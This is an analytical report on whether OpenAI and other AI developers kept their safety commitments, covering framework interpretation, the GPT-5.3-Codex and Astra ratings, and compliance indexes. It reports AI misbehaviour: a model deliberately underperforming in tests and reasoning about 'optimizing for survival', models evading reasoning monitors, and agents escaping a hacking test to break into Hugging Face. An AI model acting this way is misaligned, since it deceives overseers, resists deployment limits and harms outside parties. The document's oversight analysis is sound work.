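Test conditions can differ from ordinary use even when the tested version is the one released. OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a note that they were "the maximum at any effort". Fortune (2026) reported that the scores may differ slightly from those of the model most people use in ChatGPT. The maximum is the right figure to publish for a test of hacking skill, because an attacker would also choose the highest setting, but for a test of factual accuracy it may give ordinary users too favourable a picture.

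### How different can two versions be?

The clearest published comparison uses FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25%. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, measured about 10% for the o3 that OpenAI released the following April. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the version that scored higher had used more computing power than the released model.

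The difference between model versions may explain only part of the gap. Epoch used a newer edition of the test, and OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

Here the released model was weaker than the one tested, which would be safer if the skill were dangerous. With o1, the released model was apparently stronger than the one tested, but OpenAI did not publish Preparedness scores for both checkpoints. Those scores would show whether the "near-final" checkpoint was close enough to the released model, and would be much more informative than a statement that results may vary slightly.

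### Did OpenAI promise more than it did?

None of the promises OpenAI had made set a minimum testing period. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Preparedness Framework require, at most, testing before release. A company could have met that deadline by doing all its tests in one afternoon, although it might have trouble showing that it had done them properly.

The closest thing to a rule about time is paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to devote sufficient resources to keeping them. The testers who told the Financial Times that they had fewer resources may have been describing a breach, but the text does not define "sufficient". The paragraph cannot apply to the hurried launch of GPT-4o, which came eight days before companies agreed to the commitments.

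Held's statement that OpenAI would allow more time in future was a kind of promise. If testers of o3 had less than a week, it's hard to see how OpenAI kept that promise for them. But Held gave no number of days and was talking about the company's own Preparedness tests, while the shortest testing periods reported for o3 may have been those of outside groups. This evidence is too thin to show that OpenAI failed to do what Held said it would.

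The case about versions is also weak. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, a near-final checkpoint with the same base model can reasonably count as the same model. Google apparently made a much larger leap when it relied on tests of Gemini 2.0 to judge Gemini 2.5. The Hiroshima code recommends testing at several checkpoints. OpenAI can fairly be criticised for describing its o1 tests vaguely for two weeks, but no promise clearly required it to repeat them.

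The reported lack of tests on fine-tuned models is more serious. A company can find out how much a determined criminal could get from a model by training a copy on specialised material, such as biology data, and testing that copy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests using custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that in the card for o3-mini, OpenAI mentions such a result only for GPT-4o.

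OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. This does not address whether it kept its own commitment. It has a better defence in the o3-mini card, where it wrote that it aimed to test the "worst known case" and used "custom post-training" to bring out a model's abilities. But "custom post-training" may refer only to training a model not to refuse, which would show what the model already knows, whereas fine-tuning it on biology data might teach it something new.

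Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report Adler's complaint that the new version of the Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. That version is dated 15 April 2025, one day before o3 came out. This formal revision protects OpenAI from the charge that it broke its commitment to run these tests by releasing o3. Much of the testing of o3 took place while the old version was in force, but the model had not yet been released.

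OpenAI cannot rely on the revision in the same way for o1 and o3-mini, because it released them under the old version. If that version required tests on specially trained copies of each model, and OpenAI did not do them, it failed to carry out its policy. Whether the old version required those tests depends on how one reads it. The evidence that OpenAI did not do them comes mostly from unnamed sources, with some support from what OpenAI left out of the o3-mini card. OpenAI could settle whether it did them by publishing the results of any such tests.

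OpenAI did return to this kind of testing later in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones. These tests matter most for downloadable models, because users can fine-tune them without the company's permission. They are also useful for other models, because thieves might steal the weights.

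### When is a short test enough?

Automation answers part of the complaint about time. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that has tested several models already knows many of the dangers to look for. GPT-4's testers had to work out much of this for the first time, so the same checks should now take less than six months.

However, automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of. People also need time to learn how to get the best performance out of a new model. METR's results for o1 improved significantly once METR had adapted its scaffold to the model. A company needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities before it can conclude that the model is not dangerous, but after testing o1-preview in 2024, METR wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do.

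There is also a good reason to accept tests on a near-final version. Red-teaming is supposed to find faults, and fixing them changes the model. If every change meant restarting all the tests, a company would have a reason to leave small faults unfixed. It is better to run the slow tests on a late checkpoint and repeat the quick ones after the last change, as OpenAI did with o3.

Whether a company can safely rely on expert tests of a near-final version depends on how close the result was to the danger level. Suppose the company treats a score of 60 on a hacking test as dangerous. If the near-final version scores 30 and the final version scores 33 on the same automated test, there is little reason to repeat weeks of expert testing. If the scores are 55 and 58, experts should test the final version before release, because a better scaffold alone might take it past 60.

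Testing can continue after release. OpenAI can watch how people use its models and withdraw one that turns out to be harmful, and users will try far more things than any group of testers could. METR has written that testing capabilities before deployment is not enough "by itself" to manage the risks. But later tests come too late to prevent harm that happens before they are finished or, as with UK AISI's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, to affect the decision to release the model.

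## Who decides what an ambiguous safety policy required?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work alone for long periods. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Even under OpenAI's reading, the company had little evidence that the model could do without the safeguards.

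### The sentence and the explanation

A table in OpenAI's framework lists the risks and safeguards for each capability level. Under High cybersecurity, one of the safeguards begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". This entry applies to large-scale use inside the company and refers to Appendix C.2 for details. It contains no condition about autonomy.

OpenAI explained in a note on internal deployment in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said the "intended meaning" was that a model needs these safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a task with many steps, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI said it would make this more explicit in future versions.

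The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The stakes were higher than in earlier disputes because SB 53 had just come into force, with possible penalties in the millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

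OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the risk column of the same table, where it had already written that a model with long-range autonomy that could get around technical controls might compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards are supposed to match the risks beside them, so if this risk arises only with autonomy, it makes sense to require the safeguards only for autonomous models.

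Other parts of the framework fit this reading less well. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report whenever a model reaches High in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that the entry applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy, and that it appears under the heading "Potential response".

Appendix C.2 is stronger evidence that the requirement could apply to models without autonomy. It lists the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". Showing that a model is not autonomous is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have had little reason to list it if the requirement had never applied to such models.

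Under both readings, OpenAI needs no other protections to use a model that cannot act alone, but the readings differ on the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed a written case, reviewed by its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy or that other safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's reading required this case only if the company found that the model was autonomous.

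OpenAI might have been able to make the case. Appendix C.2 also accepts evidence that a model's values are sound, including monitoring of past use that finds no significant misbehaviour. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex coding agents for five months and thought the results suggested "a low propensity for misalignment". But the monitoring was not in real time, and OpenAI wrote that the monitoring could not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had also found that a near-final version of the model sometimes underperformed on purpose, and that in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment.

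OpenAI has therefore admitted that its monitoring was not good enough for the report, but it has not admitted that it owed one.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. A proxy evaluation measures something related to a skill when no direct test is available. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. One proxy it named was TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

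Proxies are reasonable to use when nothing better exists, but they are a weak basis for ruling out a capability. OpenAI had not said in advance what score would indicate autonomy, so no score could clearly have shown that it was wrong.

The other results in the card are mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

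OpenAI used two standards of proof in the same document. It treated this model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, although it had no definitive evidence. For autonomy, it was satisfied because it had no evidence that the model had the capability. OpenAI may well have been right that the model could not complete a long attack alone, but under the cybersecurity standard it would have had to explain how it could rule out long-range autonomy without a robust test. Apollo had cautioned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on inability.

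OpenAI also had time to prepare. In November 2025, it wrote in its report on an earlier coding model that it expected models to reach High for cybersecurity "in the near future". That was a good time to check what the rating would require and to write the missing test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and on a more capable unreleased model.

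OpenAI could hardly give the same answer it gave in February, because these models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model behind the break-in "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". Under either reading of the framework, OpenAI now needed safeguards against misalignment whenever it deployed such a model internally at large scale.

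OpenAI could still argue that a test is research and not deployment. The distinction is fair for a model that stays inside its isolated environment, but these models got out. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had tools. So it had some of the safeguards critics were asking about, but not for everything its models were doing.

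OpenAI later summarized its investigation in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company said the models had been "operating with reduced safeguards" so that it could fully test their cyber skills, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Part of that reduction had a good reason, because the framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse. But a tester can turn off a model's refusals without weakening the controls that keep it contained. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

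The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the incident. Safety experts had already made a separate charge in July, that the models might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level.

### Why "all severity levels" left room for doubt

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help.
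- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

At that point OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Calvin told Nolan that it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition. Johnston also thought a plain reading supported this, because the agents had spent a weekend trying different approaches and used several previously unknown flaws against real systems.

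But Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. "Of all severity levels" may mean that a model must be able to exploit the most serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Outsiders did not know whether the flaws in this case were that serious. The condition also requires success in "many" systems. One break-in cannot establish whether a model has that ability, because a model may be capable of more than it does on one weekend.

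The second condition does not mention severity, so the doubt about that phrase does not settle the matter. The condition depends on whether the strategy was new and the targets were well protected. The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, which is at least as independent as the condition requires. But OpenAI later removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research systems and reduced standing access rights, so some of the defences the agents got past may have been too weak to count.

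OpenAI had the best evidence on all of this, but its spokesperson did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level and instead promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers. OpenAI came closest to answering on 7 August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not say whether it had reassessed Sol after the break-in. It said that its upcoming model Astra had not been involved, but did not name the unreleased model that had been or explain how that model compared with the threshold.

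The claim that OpenAI overlooked a Critical model is therefore unproven. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made the more modest point, which is hard to dispute, that OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold works if the incident did not cross it.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI mainly wanted to announce that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Readers can use its later posts to compare its rating of the model with its decisions about development.

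| Date in 2026 | Rating of Astra | Development |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | None published | Two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Pause in Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Possibly Critical | Smaller-scale training continuing; largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Possibly Critical | Large training run restarted |
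| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | Public release as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the rating was stronger than any public evidence about the July models. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, one of which gave it full control of the operating system. Johnston had suggested that the threshold might require this kind of result. OpenAI's published examples cover a few systems, so it does not seem to have taken "many" very literally, and in this case it chose the more cautious reading.

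OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as Critical. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), UK AISI said its own tests supported the rating for both models.

It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, but the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which a company could do in a day. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same post where it said Critical was possible. However, the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts when it finished setting the Critical standard.

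OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes this as a precaution it has taken. By the same standard, the clause applied from 7 August. OpenAI might also argue that the clause did not apply until it was sure of the rating, but that would be inconsistent with how it treated GPT-5.3-Codex. An ordinary reader would expect "halt further development" to mean more than pausing the work that did not yet comply, but OpenAI did delay valuable training and apply new safeguards before the release.

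OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes those safeguards. The company encrypted saved versions of the model, restricted access to them, and isolated the systems that ran it. It used tools to monitor all internal use of Astra and could call in staff to stop a task. An Astra model had to pass alignment tests before the company used it internally, and only a limited group could use it at first. In August, OpenAI had estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

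These are much more substantial than February's after-the-fact monitoring, though OpenAI still decided for itself that they were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning "under adversarial conditions", such as when testers instruct them to. In one of these tests, a monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every successful attack. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately and secretly underperforming in tests.

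### Had the text changed by then?

In February OpenAI promised clearer wording, and on 18 August it wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version, which would be a formal revision.

OpenAI had apparently not updated the framework when it released Astra. On 1 September, it still linked the framework's name to its announcement of the April 2025 version, and the Astra system card mentions no newer one. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it therefore seems not to have done so. This evidence is from September, so it does not rule out a revision before GPT-6.2 Astra.

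OpenAI had meanwhile adopted the February interpretation in its description of what the framework requires. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment given the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Under the April 2025 text, a Critical rating alone requires safeguards during development. Mentioning autonomy made no difference for Astra, which had both the cyber capabilities and the autonomy, but it suggests that OpenAI was now applying a condition that is not in the safeguards column.

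The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) released on 28 May, repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as its Tier 3 for cyber offence. But its section on mitigations has no instruction to halt development. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce that risk enough. The company describes the two documents as working together, and it has not withdrawn the halt clause. But because the documents attach different consequences to the same threshold, OpenAI has another choice about which promise it is carrying out.

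### Who has the last word?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles whether the framework covers a model, but no similar rule covers unclear safeguard requirements. In general, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected violations, which the company promises to investigate. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

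Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the framework does not guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk. This is true in the sense that OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains. But the text still has an effect. OpenAI had to explain itself in February because the framework contained a definite requirement, and critics could ask a specific question in July because of the halt clause.

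### Clarifying a policy or narrowing it

Suppose a company's policy requires outside testing of every "major" model, and the company has always had its new flagship models tested. When one flagship falls behind schedule, the company says it only ever meant "major" to cover models larger than their predecessors, and releases this one without the test. The policy now requires less, but a comparison of old and new versions of the document would show no change.

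A reinterpretation can be a silent change even when the company states it openly somewhere else. It is also hard to challenge, because only the company knows what it originally meant. If the company calls the new reading its "intended meaning", it can also say that nothing has changed and that it therefore owes no public update under the Seoul commitments.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation on the day of the release. Without that note, and the admission about monitoring in the same section, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing drafts or internal guidance from before February that tie the safeguards to autonomy. Until it does, outsiders have good reason to go by the policy's plain wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it, since that side could have been clearer,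 and the same reasoning applies to a company's safety policy.

There is a serious case for leaving companies room for judgement. A model that is good at finding software flaws but loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to escape or sabotage anything, and staff could make better use of the time they would spend guarding against that. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, and if every precautionary rating automatically required the full safeguards, staff might feel pressure to give lower ratings. And in August 2026 OpenAI needed to impose new controls at once, before it had finished rewriting its policy. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", eWeek reported.

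These arguments mostly support flexibility in how a company meets a requirement, and Appendix C.2 already offered OpenAI several ways to do that. They give less support for letting the company decide, at the time of a release, that the requirement does not apply.

A company could keep most of this flexibility by adding precautions immediately and updating the text later. If one reading of the policy would remove a precaution, the company would follow the stricter reading until it had published an amendment. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have needed to add a sentence about autonomy to the framework, along with the test it would use and the score that would count, before relying on that sentence. Critics might still have called the change a weakening of the policy, and OpenAI would have had to defend it as one.

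## How often do companies do what they promised?

Nobody has measured how often AI companies keep their safety promises. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and GPT-5.3-Codex became public because critics thought something had gone wrong, so they aren't a representative sample. In the closest thing to a general count, a study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found public evidence that by the end of 2024, 16 companies had done about 53% of what they promised. The true figure could be much higher, because companies don't publish everything they do. Newer indexes cover 2025 and 2026, but they mostly grade companies against the graders' standards rather than the companies' promises.

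### The White House study

The researchers scored each of 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a point only if the company had published adequate evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and at first agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (about 76%). The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Two people giving points at random, at the same rate as the researchers, would agree about half the time, so the scores depend more on judgement than the yes-or-no format suggests.

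OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership counted as evidence that a company shared information with its rivals. But that can explain at most two of the 30 points. The larger developers may have done more, or they may have had more staff to write up what they did.

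The averages for the eight pledges vary widely:

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
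| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The study gives two averages for this pledge because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, in two ways. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models. The abstract's average of 17% counts it as one of 11 companies that scored zero. The detailed tables give it full marks because the pledge did not apply to it, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. No company earned more than two of the three points through its own security measures.

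The watermarking score is high for a similar reason. Eight companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any pledge. Without all the points that companies received by default, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 49%. Despite these watermarking scores, Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the use of tools for marking and tracing AI-made content "remains inconsistent".

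### What companies published about their models

The results for the public reporting pledge are the most relevant to late and missing safety reports. The researchers divided this pledge into seven questions about each company's flagship model.

| Subject of the published information | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
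| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies got 64% of the available points on average. They got 86% on the first four subjects, which any customer would expect a product's documentation to cover, but 35% on the last three, which concern safety. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for safety evaluations. Anthropic was the only company to get all seven points. Apple got one, for describing what its model could do.

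Because the companies promised to publish this information, a missing report is fairly good evidence that a company broke its promise. But a score of zero does not always mean that it did. Nvidia published safety results for its model but got no point for safety evaluations because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Amazon described its red-teaming but left out the results, which the pledge specifically requires. However, Amazon signed in July 2023, when the pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and it could reasonably argue that its Nova model was not one of them.

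The researchers also didn't penalize lateness. They checked what was public at the end of 2024, so a report published three weeks after a release earned the same point as one published on release day.

### What does a zero mean?

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero on all three questions about red-teaming. In its documents, the company did not say whether the internal exercises covered the risks named in the pledge, or show that the external ones were part of an organised programme. Salesforce may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and described the work badly.

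An observed score of 53% can reflect different rates of kept promises, depending on how much companies document. If they publish proof of 80% of the promised things they do, the score implies that they have done about 66% of what they promised (53% ÷ 0.8). If they document everything, they have done 53%. If they document only 53% of what they do, they could have kept every promise and still received the same score.

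This assumes, too generously, that no company got a point for something it did not do. The researchers gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard, even when a company was also doing things that undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming largely because of the o1 system card, but the outside red-teamers in that card tested an earlier version of the model.

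If companies also get a point for one in ten of the things they failed to do, the equation becomes 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.53, and *p* falls from 66% to about 61%. Nobody knows the real value of either rate, 0.8 or 0.1, so these figures only show how much *p* depends on them.

Companies probably also differ in how much of their work they document. If two companies each do 70% of what they promised, but one documents 90% of its work and the other 50%, they will score 63% and 35%, and the gap will come entirely from documentation. Documentation probably varies between pledges too, since a company has good reason not to describe exactly how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security criteria, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

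Several companies have published statements about how they meet the commitments, but the researchers disagreed with some of these statements. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the pledge to share information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers had more praise for a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

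It is therefore safest to read the 53% as the share of promised actions that the public could confirm at the end of 2024. That figure predates the 2025 and 2026 releases discussed so far, and nobody seems to have repeated the study.

### Grades for conduct in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

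| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

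The grades for risk assessment are the most useful here because, for these, the institute asked reviewers to look at the assessments companies had carried out, not what they had promised. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before deployment, and independent review of the results. The three leading companies score about the same on risk assessment, and much higher than most of the others.

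But the reviewers graded against an absolute standard of good practice, so a C+ does not mean that a company kept most of its promises, and a company that promised very little and did all of it could still fail. The overall grade also covers things that few companies promised anything about, such as military use of their models, and one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The change since winter is also hard to interpret, because the institute added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to safety incidents.

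The panel is distinguished but has views of its own. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The grades average seven people's judgements, so this is no reason to dismiss them, but it does matter to anyone who wants to treat them as a neutral measurement.

The institute concludes that the reassuring public messages of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their commercial conduct and positions on legislation. In its view, this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute mostly compares companies' general statements with their general behavior, so its comparison does not show how many specific promises they broke.

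A different finding got more attention. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report showed that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. The clearest examples are pledges to pause development, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped. Where a company did this by publishing a new text, it formally revised its policy, and the change should not be counted as a broken promise.

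The index compares policy with practice in one area, whistleblowing, where it has separate indicators for the quality of a company's policy and for how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. More pairs of indicators like this would make it possible to measure decoupling directly.

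### Who published a framework after Seoul?

One promise in the Seoul commitments had a deadline, which makes it easier to check than most. The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, built a tracker to follow it. In a press release of 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the group announced that most of the 16 original signatories had "failed to live up to every component of the promise", including Mistral, Meta and xAI (The Midas Project, 2025).

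"Every component" is a strict test because a company that left out one required element falls into the same group as one that did nothing. Meta and xAI had each published a document by then, although xAI's was a draft, while Mistral had published none. The results also depend on one reading of what the Seoul text requires a framework to contain, and much of that text is open to interpretation.

A cruder count, of how many companies have published a framework at all, avoids this problem. According to the August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined the original 16, and twelve companies had published a policy. So at most 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%, had published one about six months after the original deadline. This is the closest thing to a compliance rate for a Seoul promise, though it covers only the writing of a policy.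 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* graded the contents of such policies, which also doesn't show whether companies follow them.

At least one company that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework still had not done so in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, which signed under the name Zhipu, has no published framework. It reports the same of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but neither was an original signatory, so the Seoul list gives no reason to say that they broke a promise. The institute's index does not separate these cases. It gives Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks instead of an F, largely because of the Chinese regulations they operate under.

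### Is transparency getting worse?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a Stanford-led index, suggests that companies have become less open. Published in December 2025, it scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to how they enforce their rules for users. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

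The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several of them harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that stops submitting a report can lose points even if nothing else changes, although refusing to submit one is not a sign of openness.

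Some of the decline is real, since the researchers found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they once disclosed. Meta fell by 29 points and OpenAI by 14, while Google fell by six, Anthropic by five and Amazon by two. Tougher indicators probably do not explain all of Meta's fall, since they should have affected all five companies.

A low score in the transparency index is an even weaker sign of a broken promise than one in the White House study, because many of the indicators cover things the safety pledges don't require companies to disclose, such as how much water they used to train a model. The two measures can give very different results. IBM scored 53% in the White House study and OpenAI 83%, but IBM came first in the transparency index, while OpenAI was in a middle group that averaged 36. Differences in approach are unlikely to explain much of this, because the two studies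 share a method and some authors.

One of the 100 indicators measures whether the developer evaluates a model's risks before release and discloses the results "concurrent with release", which comes close to measuring whether the safety report was on time. But Wan and colleagues apply it to only one flagship model per company, so a late report on any other model would not affect the score.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organisations disclose after releasing a model and finds uneven progress. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review covered more than 150 documents and assessed how well companies share information such as how people use their models and what incidents occur. Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.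 If companies start reporting to regulators what they used to publish, their scores in all of these studies could fall even while they do more of what they promised.

### What the international review found

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. In the 2026 edition's list of the year's main developments, Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but they give no figure there for how often companies follow them.

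### The missing count

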